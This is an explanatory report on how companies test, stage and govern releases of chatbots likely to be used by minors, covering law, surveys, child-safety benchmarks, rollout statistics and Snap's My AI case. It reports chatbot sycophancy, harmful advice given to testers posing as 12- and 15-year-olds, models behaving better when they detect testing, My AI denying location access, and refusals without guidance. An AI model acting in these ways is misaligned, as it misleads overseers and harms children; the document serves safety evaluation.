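# Release governance for consumer AI products likely to be used by minors

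## What release governance is and why minors change it

Release governance is the set of rules, reviews and decisions that determine whether a company releases a product, when, and to whom. For a consumer AI product, most of this happens inside the company, where staff test the product, managers weigh the results, and someone approves the launch. The rest comes from statutes, regulators and courts. Release governance is harder when users are likely to include minors (people under 18, though laws often treat children under 13 separately), because the company often does not know which users are minors, and tests on adults may not predict how the product will affect a 13-year-old.

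### From trained model to public launch

Suppose a company that runs a popular messaging app pays a developer for access to a large language model so that it can add a chatbot. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on chatbots and children, describes a model as a neural network, a web of adjustable connections that training has tuned to predict the next fragment of text. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. This makes it more helpful but also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The developer makes the first release decision when it judges the model fit to supply to other companies. The messaging company makes the next when it chooses that model.

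Engineers turn a model into a product by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They may add personas (a tutor, a celebrity, a boyfriend), a memory of earlier chats, and notifications that invite the user back. They also choose the settings that apply at each age. Each of these choices can change the risk even though the model stays the same. If a 14-year-old has fallen out with her friends, a tutor persona with no memory may offer a line of sympathy and return to algebra. If the same model has a romantic persona, recalls the quarrel for weeks and messages her at eleven at night, she can form a relationship with it. A developer's tests of the model without these features would not cover that risk.

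California's legal definition of a companion chatbot also depends on the product. It covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and video game characters, but the Assembly Committee thinks it could cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The law places its duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, whether or not that company built the model. In the example, the operator is the messaging company.

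The operator next decides what minimum age to set and how thoroughly to check users' ages. It also decides what to test. Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave badly so that staff can count the failures and fix them. The results should feed into a risk assessment, a written judgement of which harms the product could cause, how likely they are and what the company has done about them. Named people then hold a launch review, in which they approve, delay or refuse the release. If they approve it, they choose between opening the chatbot to everyone at once and a staged rollout, which goes to successively larger or different groups with a decision at each step about whether to continue.

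The sequence continues after launch. A new model version, longer memory or new personas may be a substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes what the product does or how well it does it, and someone has to decide whether the update needs a new review. Someone also needs the power to withdraw the product. According to the Assembly Committee, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asking for safety tests before release and well-documented recall procedures. Their request for tests referred to "models", so, read narrowly, it would not cover the persona or the late-night message.

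Four questions can be put to any launch of this kind.

- What did the company test? The answer should distinguish the model from the finished product, and say whether the testers wrote as minors do and for how long they kept a conversation going.
- Who got the product first? A company can begin with its own staff or with adult volunteers, or it can begin with teenagers.
- What happened to warnings? An internal risk finding is any test result, study, staff warning or user report inside the company that points to possible harm. It matters only if it reaches someone able to act on it.
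- Who decided? A launch may have a named approver with authority to refuse, or it may go ahead because nobody stopped it.

### How minors come to be among the users

Some products are made for minors, such as a chatbot in a toy or a teenage version of an assistant. Far more often, minors use general products whose ordinary terms allow them. The most popular chatbots set their minimum age at 13, so a 15-year-old is allowed to use a product designed mainly for adults. Some younger children use these products despite the limit. The Youth AI Safety Institute, in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had done so. Getting access can take very little effort. ChatGPT works without an account, and other AI tools are built into products children already use, such as Google Search (Common Sense Media, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*,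 2026).

Lawmakers have used three main tests to decide when an operator owes duties to a young audience, and they differ in how well they cover these groups. Two come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 US federal law that protects the personal data of children under 13. It applies to a service "directed to children", which regulators judge by factors such as subject matter, characters, advertising and actual audience. It also applies to a general service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Aiming a companion app at 15-year-olds does not by itself meet either test, because the intended users are too old.

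An actual-knowledge standard also lets an operator reduce its duties by not finding out its users' ages. California's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, uses a similar condition for all minors. If an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit output. A 15-year-old who has entered a false birth year may get none of these protections. The law also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which applies to users of every age.

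Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the test is instead whether a covered service is "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. Broadly, a service meets this test if children can access it and either a significant number of them already do or it is of a kind likely to attract them. A provider may conclude that children cannot access its service only if its age checks normally keep them out. Whether the provider intends to serve children, or knows that it does, therefore matters little. Of the three tests, this one best fits the products most minors use.

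Any duty that depends on age needs age assurance, a method of establishing a user's age or age band. The weakest method is to ask users their age. Stronger ones include inspecting an identity document, estimating age from a face scan, and age prediction, which uses behaviour and account data to infer whether a user is probably a minor. *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that among British children with social media profiles whom a service had asked to prove their age, 28% had encountered a face scan and 14% a request for a document and a selfie. Age prediction runs in the background, so children rarely notice it and surveys of them cannot measure it. 5% of children told Ofcom they had got round an age check, though 16% said they could.

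Stronger age checks reduce adults' privacy somewhat, because an operator has to check everyone to find the minors. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes age checks for all users and instead proposes a "child flag" that a parent would set once on a child's device. The operating system would pass the flag to apps and websites, so the chatbot company would collect no extra personal data. But the flag is optional, so it would do nothing for children whose parents never set it, and 44% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey said no parent had talked with them about using AI safely.

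### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The newest American figures come from two surveys of people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The first, which ran from 18 to 26 March 2026 with 1,204 respondents, found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot. The second, which the group's Youth AI Safety Institute published on 27 October 2026, covered a nationally representative sample of 1,211. It found that 77% of teenagers had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Among children aged 9 to 12, the figure was 58% in the March survey and nearly half in the October survey, probably because the October survey asked about use in free time.

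Most of this use is practical. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to look for information and 54% for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the Center's full report, shows that only 12% had got emotional support from one.

Estimates of how many minors use AI for companionship depend heavily on the wording of the question. The most often repeated figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 (MediaPost, *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*). The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included tools such as ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).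 Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Narrower questions produce much smaller numbers. In Britain, where 56% of children aged 8 to 17 have used AI, Ofcom found that 11% of those users had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

Asking a chatbot for help with low mood lies somewhere in between, and it is becoming more common. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought such help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier. The newer survey covered 1,009 people in November 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 school students between October 2025 and April 2026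 and found a far higher figure, nearly three in five. Those students attended schools enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so the nationally representative 19.2% is the safer estimate for the whole country.

### Benefits, harms and the limits of evidence from adults

Chatbots can help minors with schoolwork. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas says he has chatbots write practice test questions, and a 17-year-old in Massachusetts says she uses them to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. Children who struggle to concentrate use AI for schoolwork more than others do. Teenagers can also talk to chatbots at any time without being judged, which matters most to those with nobody else to ask. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of the 12% who had used generative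 AI for their mental health, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not reliably last, and that experiences were worse when AI was used in place of care.

Some harms occur in a single reply that contains sexual content or encourages self-harm, violence or drug use. Parents have reported all of these to the state attorneys general, and families have alleged several of them in lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. It is harder to establish how often they occur. In the March survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, which could mean anything from a swear word to a dangerous instruction. Other harms build up over months, as a child comes to depend on the chatbot or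 lets friendships lapse. Of the children who used AI daily, 42% said a month without it would be hard.

Researchers have not settled whether chatbots make young people unhappy. Students who turned to AI in distress had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts, but Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's school research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that each may contribute to the other. Either way, the teenagers who could gain most from a patient listener overlap with those whom a bad reply could hurt most. A ban would therefore take that listener away from the same teenagers whom a careless launch would expose to bad replies.

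Passing safety tests with adults is weak evidence that a product is safe for minors, although a dangerous answer to an adult tester is a warning about minors too. Fraser and colleagues, whom the Assembly Committee quotes, argue that companions that demand nothing in return may foster unrealistic expectations of other people, particularly in younger users whose capacity for relationships is still developing. Children may also take answers more literally than adults do. Only 35% of respondents to the March survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, although adults might do little better. Minors also differ by age. The Jed Foundation found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to turn to AI when sad, stressed or lonely, even though they used it less overall.

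An operator that launches first and relies on complaints to find problems will hear about only a fraction of them. Of the children who had seen something unsuitable, only a third told a trusted adult.

### Three forms of control

Governments can intervene at different points. They can require an outside body to examine and approve a product before a company may sell it, as is usual for new medicines. This can stop a harmful product before any child uses it. But approval is slow and needs examiners who know what to look for. It also suits medicines better than software that changes every few weeks, unless each substantial change is resubmitted for approval.

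Under self-assessment, the company decides whether to release a product but must first look for risks and record what it finds. California's Adam's Law takes this approach. The company knows its product best and can assess it quickly, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. Such laws may therefore add an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the company has the required safeguards and follows them.

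Liability after harm doesn't require a company to get permission or file paperwork before launch. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The threat of damages may make a company careful before launch, and a lawsuit can make internal warnings public. But the family has to learn what the chatbot said and prove in court that it is connected to the injury. In the survey that HealthDay reported, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice said they had told no one.

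## Testing a chatbot for minors and releasing it in stages

Before releasing a chatbot to all users, an operator can check how it treats minors by testing it in invented conversations or by releasing it to a small group. Invented conversations put no child at risk but may not resemble real use. A small release shows real use, but any failure affects a real person. With either method, ruling out a rare failure takes far more conversations than most published tests contain.

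### Designing a test in a minor's voice

Testers start by listing the harms that matter at each age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) for ages 7 to 11. In one example, a child asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer may still be wrong for that child, who needs a short, concrete explanation. Teenagers need a different list. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians on simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. Their 22 criteria cover matters such as indirect signs of suicide risk, advice about medication and emotional dependence on the chatbot. A list limited to the best-known dangers will miss others. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit mentions of suicide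 and self-harm but were still unsafe across the wider range of conditions that affect young people.

The testers then write prompts for each harm in the words a minor would use. Children often give no sign of their age, so Arif and colleagues asked each of 500 questions in three forms: as a plain question, with wording that suggested a child, and as a plain question with an instruction stating that the user was aged 7 to 11. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers of 13 models improved by an average of 0.89 points when the wording suggested a child and by 1.67 points when the instruction stated the age. An operator therefore has to test the product both with its age checks working and with them failing, because testing only the teenage mode doesn't show what happens to a 15-year-old who has entered a false birth year.

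Long test conversations are harder to write in advance because what a teenager types next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Mock and colleagues had clinicians write 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts for the teenager to reveal later. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction, such as agreeing or pushing back. Because the copies were identical up to that point, comparing them shows how much the teenager's reaction matters.

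The operator should run all these tests on the finished product, with its personas, memory and age settings. Most published benchmarks send text straight to the model through an API, the interface developers use, so they don't test any safeguards in the app. OpenAI also runs its main content tests on the model alone. Some outside testers examine finished products. KORA, a public benchmark of child safety, covers 11 apps in their default settings. Researchers at Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on Google's AI search from accounts set up for children and teenagers.

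Thousands of conversations are too many for people to grade, so testers use another language model as a judge and check a sample of its decisions. In SAFE-Teen, the judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions. But most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a second parent who graded the same replies agreed with the first 78% of the time.

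The definition of a failure can change the result more than the choice of judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a dummy model that refused every prompt, and it passed 99.9% of the time. Arif and colleagues count a refusal without guidance as a fault, and they found this fault in 83.8% of replies about self-harm. A child who has just disclosed self-harm needs more than a refusal, so a test for minors should fail a reply that refuses without offering guidance.

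The operator should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a team close to its launch date can easily decide that whatever score it got is good enough. The operator should also set a separate mark for each harm. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest overall failure rate in CAREBench, 2.3%, but it failed 26% of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependence. Its overall rate was still low because eight of the twelve categories concern people who use AI to target children, and the model did far better on most of those.

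After engineers fix the failures, the testers rerun the whole test, since a fix in one area can cause failures in another. Some of the prompts must be new, because the model may pass the old ones only by having learned them. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues keep a private pool of prompts for this purpose.

### What the published tests found

The benchmarks from 2025 mostly used single prompts. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) studied how pupils used and misused a chatbot in a middle school, then tested whether six models refused unsuitable questions. The results varied widely between models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used separate tests for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 and found serious failures among eight leading models. *SproutBench* (2025) covers three age groups and 20 types of risk. Mock and colleagues count 1,283 test items in SproutBench and 299 in MinorBench.

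The 2026 benchmarks add longer conversations and more detailed published scores. Herlin reports KORA's results in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*.

| Benchmark | Simulated users | Test material | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIDBench (Arif and colleagues) | Aged 7 to 11 | 500 questions and 100 conversation scenarios | 13 | Average score of 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5 with no sign of age; above 3.8 for every model when told the age |
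| CAREBench (Krishna-Kumar and colleagues) | Children, and people who target them | 500 single prompts | 7 | Failure rates from 2.3% to 58% |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | Aged 13 to 17 | 106 scenarios in 983 versions | 18 | 43.3% failures; 24.9% with a system prompt written for teenagers |
| KORA (Herlin) | Aged 7 to 17 | Scenarios in 25 risk categories | 32 | The average model failed nearly half |

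These rates are not comparable with one another, and none of them estimates how often a real child gets a bad answer. In SAFE-Teen, for instance, a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. A chatbot that failed one version in ten at random would therefore fail the criterion 61% of the time in a scenario with nine versions.

The system prompt in the SAFE-Teen benchmark stated that the user was 13 to 17 and set rules such as avoiding emotional dependence. With this prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these arose, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. The instructions worked much better at stopping a behaviour they named than at getting chatbots to notice a hint. A company that builds its teenage mode mainly from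 such instructions should expect the same gap.

Safeguards also weakened as conversations went on. Without the teenage system prompt, failure rates on substance misuse and on diagnosing mental illness each rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. In KIDBench, the quality of replies fell by up to 0.96 points over five turns, and telling the model the child's age did not significantly slow the decline. Most of the decline came from stock refusals and a loss of warmth, while harmful content increased little. Vals AI, the evaluation company whose staff led SAFE-Teen, cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* that presented risky or foolish plans from fictional teenagers to ten therapy and companion chatbots, which backed the plan in 19 of 60 cases.

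Developers have only recently begun to publish results of this kind. In August, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report published with the model, included the company's first scores for users under 18. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 0.808 (eating disorders) to 0.987 (self-harm). OpenAI compares these scores with those of earlier models but gives no pass mark. It reports no statistically significant differences, even though the previous model scored only 0.635 on eating disorders. Under the usual test for comparing two proportions, a gap that wide becomes significant with somewhere between 50 and 100 independent prompts per model, so the eating-disorder test set was probably no larger than that. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements in all six under-18 categories, this time with the protections for minors switched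 on.

The August card also reports a test result that conflicts with evidence from real use. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, which were not specific to minors, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a decline OpenAI called statistically significant. But OpenAI had seen no such increase in bad replies in experiments with live users, and it released the model while it investigated the difference. How much weight the live result deserves against the simulated one depends on how many conversations about self-harm the experiments included, which OpenAI did not report.

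### How much a clean result proves

If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and conversations fail independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and it is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a test with no failures.

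If a test of 4,000 prompts, the size of one outside test of ChatGPT for Teens, had found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/4,000, or 0.075%. The product could still fail up to 750 times in a million conversations. By the same calculation, an operator would need to run about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

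Small tests can only find common failures. KORA holds 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks. If an app passed all 104, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3%. If it passed all four conversations about a single risk, its failure rate for that risk could still be 53% (from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few conversations). KORA is still useful for comparing apps, because many models fail often, but it cannot show that an app is safe.

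Much larger tests are feasible. OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of GPT-6 Astra, redo 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation and found 42 serious problems, a rate of 0.083%. None was of the most severe kind, which puts an upper bound of about 60 in a million on the rate of such problems. Mock and colleagues generated 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, but these covered 18 chatbots under two conditions, or about 900 conversations for each combination.

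These calculations assume that test prompts are independent, which they rarely are, because testers often reach a large number by rewording the same situations. Suppose the 4,000 prompts were 400 situations, each worded ten ways. If a chatbot that mishandled one wording always mishandled the other nine, the test would amount to 400 trials, and the upper bound would be ten times higher, at 0.75%. In practice, results for different wordings will agree only partly. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, leaving about 730 effective trials and an upper bound of 0.41%, or about 4,100 failures in a million. Repeating an identical prompt can add even less information. Arif and colleagues, for example, used a setting that makes a model give essentially the same answer every time.

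Failures also cluster on particular prompts. All seven models in CAREBench failed the same three prompts in at least two of three attempts. One concerned grief after a model update, one discouraged outside help, and one presented a grooming request as a translation of teenage slang. Even a large set of easy prompts would have missed these failures.

A test can also differ from real use in ways that a larger sample won't correct. OpenAI builds its under-18 tests from its hardest cases, so a score of 0.808 on eating disorders does not mean that 19% of real conversations on the subject go wrong. If one conversation in a thousand were as hard as those in the test, those conversations would produce about 190 failures per million conversations overall. The operator has to measure from real use how common such hard conversations are. Invented prompts can also understate failures, because they cover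 only the situations that the testers thought of. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it does so will look safer than it is. OpenAI found signs of such detection in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% of the original tasks.

### Releasing to a small group first

In a staged rollout, the operator tests the chatbot on real conversations instead of invented ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way, first giving it to a small group of partners while continuing to test it. Before each stage, the operator of a chatbot that minors will use has to decide how many people take part, how long the stage lasts, what result would stop it, and how to withdraw the product.

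Suppose 3,000 users have ten conversations each during a two-week release stage, or 30,000 in total. If one conversation in 10,000 produces a dangerous reply, the stage will produce three such replies on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Those replies would reach real users, so an operator should not use a rollout to find faults that it could have found in simulation, where they would hurt nobody.

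The operator also has to learn that the failure happened, but most of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey who had seen something unsuitable did not tell a trusted adult. If the operator heard of one failure in three, it would need 90,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of hearing about one, and about nine dangerous replies would occur over that period. Software that scans conversations can find more of them, but users lose some privacy, and the software may miss kinds of failure its designers did not expect.

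A stopping rule sets in advance how many failures will pause a rollout. Suppose an operator has decided to tolerate a less serious fault, such as a crude reply, once in 10,000 conversations, and can detect every case. It might pause the rollout at the seventh case in 30,000 conversations. This rule would trigger a pause by chance about 3% of the time if the true rate were exactly the tolerated one, and 79% of the time if the true rate were three times as high. Staff can count cases daily and pause as soon as the seventh arrives, but they should not extend the stage in the hope that the rate will improve. For the gravest failures, such as encouraging self-harm, one confirmed case should be enough to pause.

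Rollback means returning users to the earlier version or removing the product. Engineers should rehearse it before the first stage, because a stopping rule does little good if withdrawal takes a week. Withdrawing a companion can also upset users who have become attached to it. Responses to the CAREBench prompt about grief after a model update suggest that chatbots handle this badly, so the operator needs to plan what to tell users and where to send them for help.

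### Slow harms and the adults-first dilemma

A larger group cannot make up for a short stage. If dependence takes three months to develop, a two-week stage will show none of it, whether 3,000 people take part or three million. Simulated conversations are also too short. KORA acknowledges that its short chats miss a bond that builds up over weeks, and SAFE-Teen stops after 20 exchanges. Because a simulated teenager has no friendships, these tests also cannot show whether a child would neglect friends. They can measure whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether a child becomes dependent.

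To detect harm that develops slowly, an operator would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not have the product. A staged rollout is a good opportunity to do this because the operator can choose at random who gets access first. Random choice would also help to show whether chatbots make teenagers unhappy, which surveys have not settled. The operator would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some measure of dependence from 5% to 6%. Few companies will want to wait months before a full launch. As a compromise, the operator could go on to the next stage but keep a comparison group without access, and track earlier signs such as late-night use and time spent per day.

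Releasing a chatbot to adults first can expose faults that affect everyone before any teenager meets them, but it may miss faults that affect only teenagers. Adults ask about different things, write differently and have different lives. They also, in effect, use a different product. OpenAI trains its models to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, for example by refusing romantic roleplay. A release to adults does not test those limits. After six months without serious problems among adults, the company would still know little about its teenage mode but might have much more confidence in it.

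Releasing the chatbot to adults first is worth doing to find faults before minors use it, provided the launch review for minors does not count the results as evidence about minors. Releasing to teenagers first would give the relevant evidence sooner, but it is hard to justify using them to find faults that adults could have found. An adults-first release also needs age checks that work. Otherwise, minors who give false birth dates will be in the adult group without the protections meant for them.

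An operator can narrow the gap by adding steps. Adult volunteers could first try the teenage mode to see whether its limits switch on. A small group of 16- and 17-year-olds could use it next, with close monitoring and an easy way to reach a person, followed by 13- to 15-year-olds. Some uncertainty would remain at each step, because older teenagers are an imperfect guide to younger ones. Delay also has a drawback, since teenagers who could have used a fairly safe product may use a worse one instead.

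### Testing without putting children at risk

Researchers cannot ethically give a suicidal 14-year-old an unproven chatbot to see what it replies, even though a real child would be the most realistic tester. Studies with minors normally need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, but many teenagers would not talk frankly if a parent might find out, and those with the most to hide from their parents would be the least likely to take part. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what they will do if a child discloses abuse. Minors can safely do other work, such as judging whether simulated messages sound real. Mock and colleagues asked clinicians, but not adolescents, to judge this.

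Most testers use adults or language models that pose as children, but both can fail to sound like a child. Three people checked 100 messages from the simulated child in KIDBench and rated 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike. An adult tester's writing may also lead the age-prediction system to classify the account as an adult's, so that the test covers the adult mode instead of the one for minors.

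Models' safeguards can also interfere with the tests. Arif and colleagues had to suppress the tendency to refuse in the model that played the child, because it might otherwise have declined to write messages on sensitive subjects. Mock and colleagues switched to an older judge for part of their analysis after the newer one refused to read the chatbots' reasoning.

The law sets a firmer limit on tests for child sexual abuse material. In the United States, producing or possessing such images is a federal crime, so a tester who prompts a model to produce one may commit that crime. The British government announced plans in November 2025 to let authorised developers and child-protection bodies test whether models can produce such images. Testers without such authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence. They can examine training data and filters, or test for conduct that often comes before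 abuse. CAREBench, by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, takes the second approach, covering grooming, impersonation and attempts to isolate a child but leaving out abuse material.

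## Snapchat's My AI and the duty to assess risk before release in Britain, the EU and Australia

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released its chatbot My AI in two stages in early 2023 and wrote a risk assessment before each one. My AI's first users included many teenagers, so Snap had a chance to learn how they used it. Even so, Britain's data protection regulator nearly suspended the chatbot there, and two American states have since sued Snap partly over the launch.

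### A rollout in two stages

Snap began considering a chatbot in January 2023. It built My AI on OpenAI's GPT technology and added its own instructions and filters. On 27 February, Snap released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, a paid version of the app that sometimes gets new features first. Enberg and Goldman (2023) reported in *Snap plans to lean into MyAI chatbot, partnerships to fuel time spent* that Snapchat+ had 2 million subscribers at the end of January and 3 million by mid-April. In its launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap warned that the chatbot could be "tricked into saying just about anything" and apologised in advance for its deficiencies.

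On 19 April, 51 days later, Snap opened My AI to everyone. IBTimes UK's *Snapchat's ChatGPT-style My AI chatbot now available to all users for free* put the audience at 750 million monthly users. According to Fortune (2023), Snap pinned the chatbot in the chat tab above conversations with friends. Non-paying users could not remove it.

Snap did learn from the first stage. On 4 April, it said in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that it had reviewed early conversations and was adding OpenAI's moderation technology, which would let the company suspend people who misused the chatbot. It had also begun to give My AI an age signal based on the birth date in each account. Until then, although Snap had the birth date, My AI apparently could not be relied on to treat a 14-year-old as 14 unless the child mentioned their age.

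Snap's main measure of safety was less informative. The company reported that only 0.01% of My AI's replies were "non-conforming", meaning that they referred to subjects such as violence, illicit drugs or sex. Two weeks later Snap (2023) said that 99.5% of replies conformed to its guidelines, which implies a failure rate 50 times as high, although the two figures may use different definitions. My AI was by then receiving nearly 2 million messages a day, so if each got one reply, the first rate would mean about 200 non-conforming replies a day and the second about 10,000. Neither rate measures how My AI treated teenagers who raised dangerous subjects, because both are averages that include a great many conversations about films, pets and maths. Harmful advice that was innocently worded might also not be counted.

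Between the two stages, The Washington Post reported tests in which outsiders asked My AI directly about dangerous subjects. West Virginia's attorney general now cites those tests in a lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and gave encouraging advice to a user who said she was 12 and planned to meet a 31-year-old man for sex. A few testers posing as children had found failures that could not be seen in Snap's average.

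Other faults remained at the general release. Two days later, Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* that the chatbot denied having location data it could access.

Teenagers were over-represented in the first stage. Snap told the British regulator that users aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in Britain from 1 March to 18 April 2023. In April as a whole, they made up about 13% of its monthly users there. Daily and monthly figures are not strictly comparable, but in 2024 teenagers were only about 14.5% of all Snapchat's daily users in Britain. The first teenagers to use My AI also belonged to a paying group that Snap considered its most engaged users. Those who came later found the chatbot pinned above their friends' messages and had not sought it out in the same way.

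Snap held its users' birth dates and could have started with adults. Instead it gave teenagers access from the first day without the age signal, which it announced only 15 days before the general release. So teenagers bore the risk of the first stage, but Snap had little time to see how the version meant for them worked.

### The impact assessment in British law

The main British duty on Snap before launch came from the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under Article 35, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", particularly if it uses new technology. The assessment must contain four elements:

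- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures planned to address those risks

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes "rights and freedoms" to cover more than privacy. The assessment can therefore cover the risk of a chatbot giving harmful advice, although the duty to assess arises only because the company handles personal data.

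Normally the company keeps the assessment and the regulator sees it only on request. Under Article 36, however, the company must consult the ICO before it starts processing data if the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards. The ICO has up to eight weeks to respond, can extend that by six weeks, and can forbid the processing. Whether the regulator hears about a risky product before launch therefore depends on how the company rates its own risk.

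### The Information Commissioner's case against Snap

Snap dated its first risk assessment 24 February 2023, three days before the release to subscribers, and its second 13 April, six days before the general release. Two more followed in May. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records that in all four, Snap called harm to users aged 13 to 17 "probable" and "significant". Snap rated the risk to them as high even after its safeguards, and marked that risk "accepted". Snap appears to have been obliged to consult the ICO before launch, but it did not.

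Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, with My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. The ICO then asked informally for the assessment. Snap declined to share it, calling it a "live document", and handed over the four versions only after the ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and lets the company respond. The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop handling British users' data for My AI until Snap produced an assessment the ICO accepted. In practice, the order would have suspended the chatbot in Britain.

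The provisional findings covered all four elements of the assessment. Snap had not clearly explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data. It had not considered whether people would tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. Its risk table gave one-word ratings without reasons. In the first two versions of the assessment, Snap stated that the general risks would be "compounded" for teenagers but listed no extra safeguards for them, although about a quarter of Snapchat+'s daily British subscribers in March were aged 13 to 17. In the first three versions, it also relied on a notice telling users not to share confidential information. Snap removed that warning from the notice in May without explaining why.

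Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November. It set out seven risks, including that teenagers might rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. For each risk, Snap explained its ratings of likelihood and severity, described its safeguards, estimated the remaining risk and said why it had rejected alternatives. A separate part covered the 15 principles of the ICO's design code for children. For example, Snap rated the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content as high before safeguards and medium after them.

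The fifth version also listed measures for teenagers. Snap instructed the model using the lower of a user's stated age and the age Snap had inferred. It rewrote the opening notice to tell teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off.

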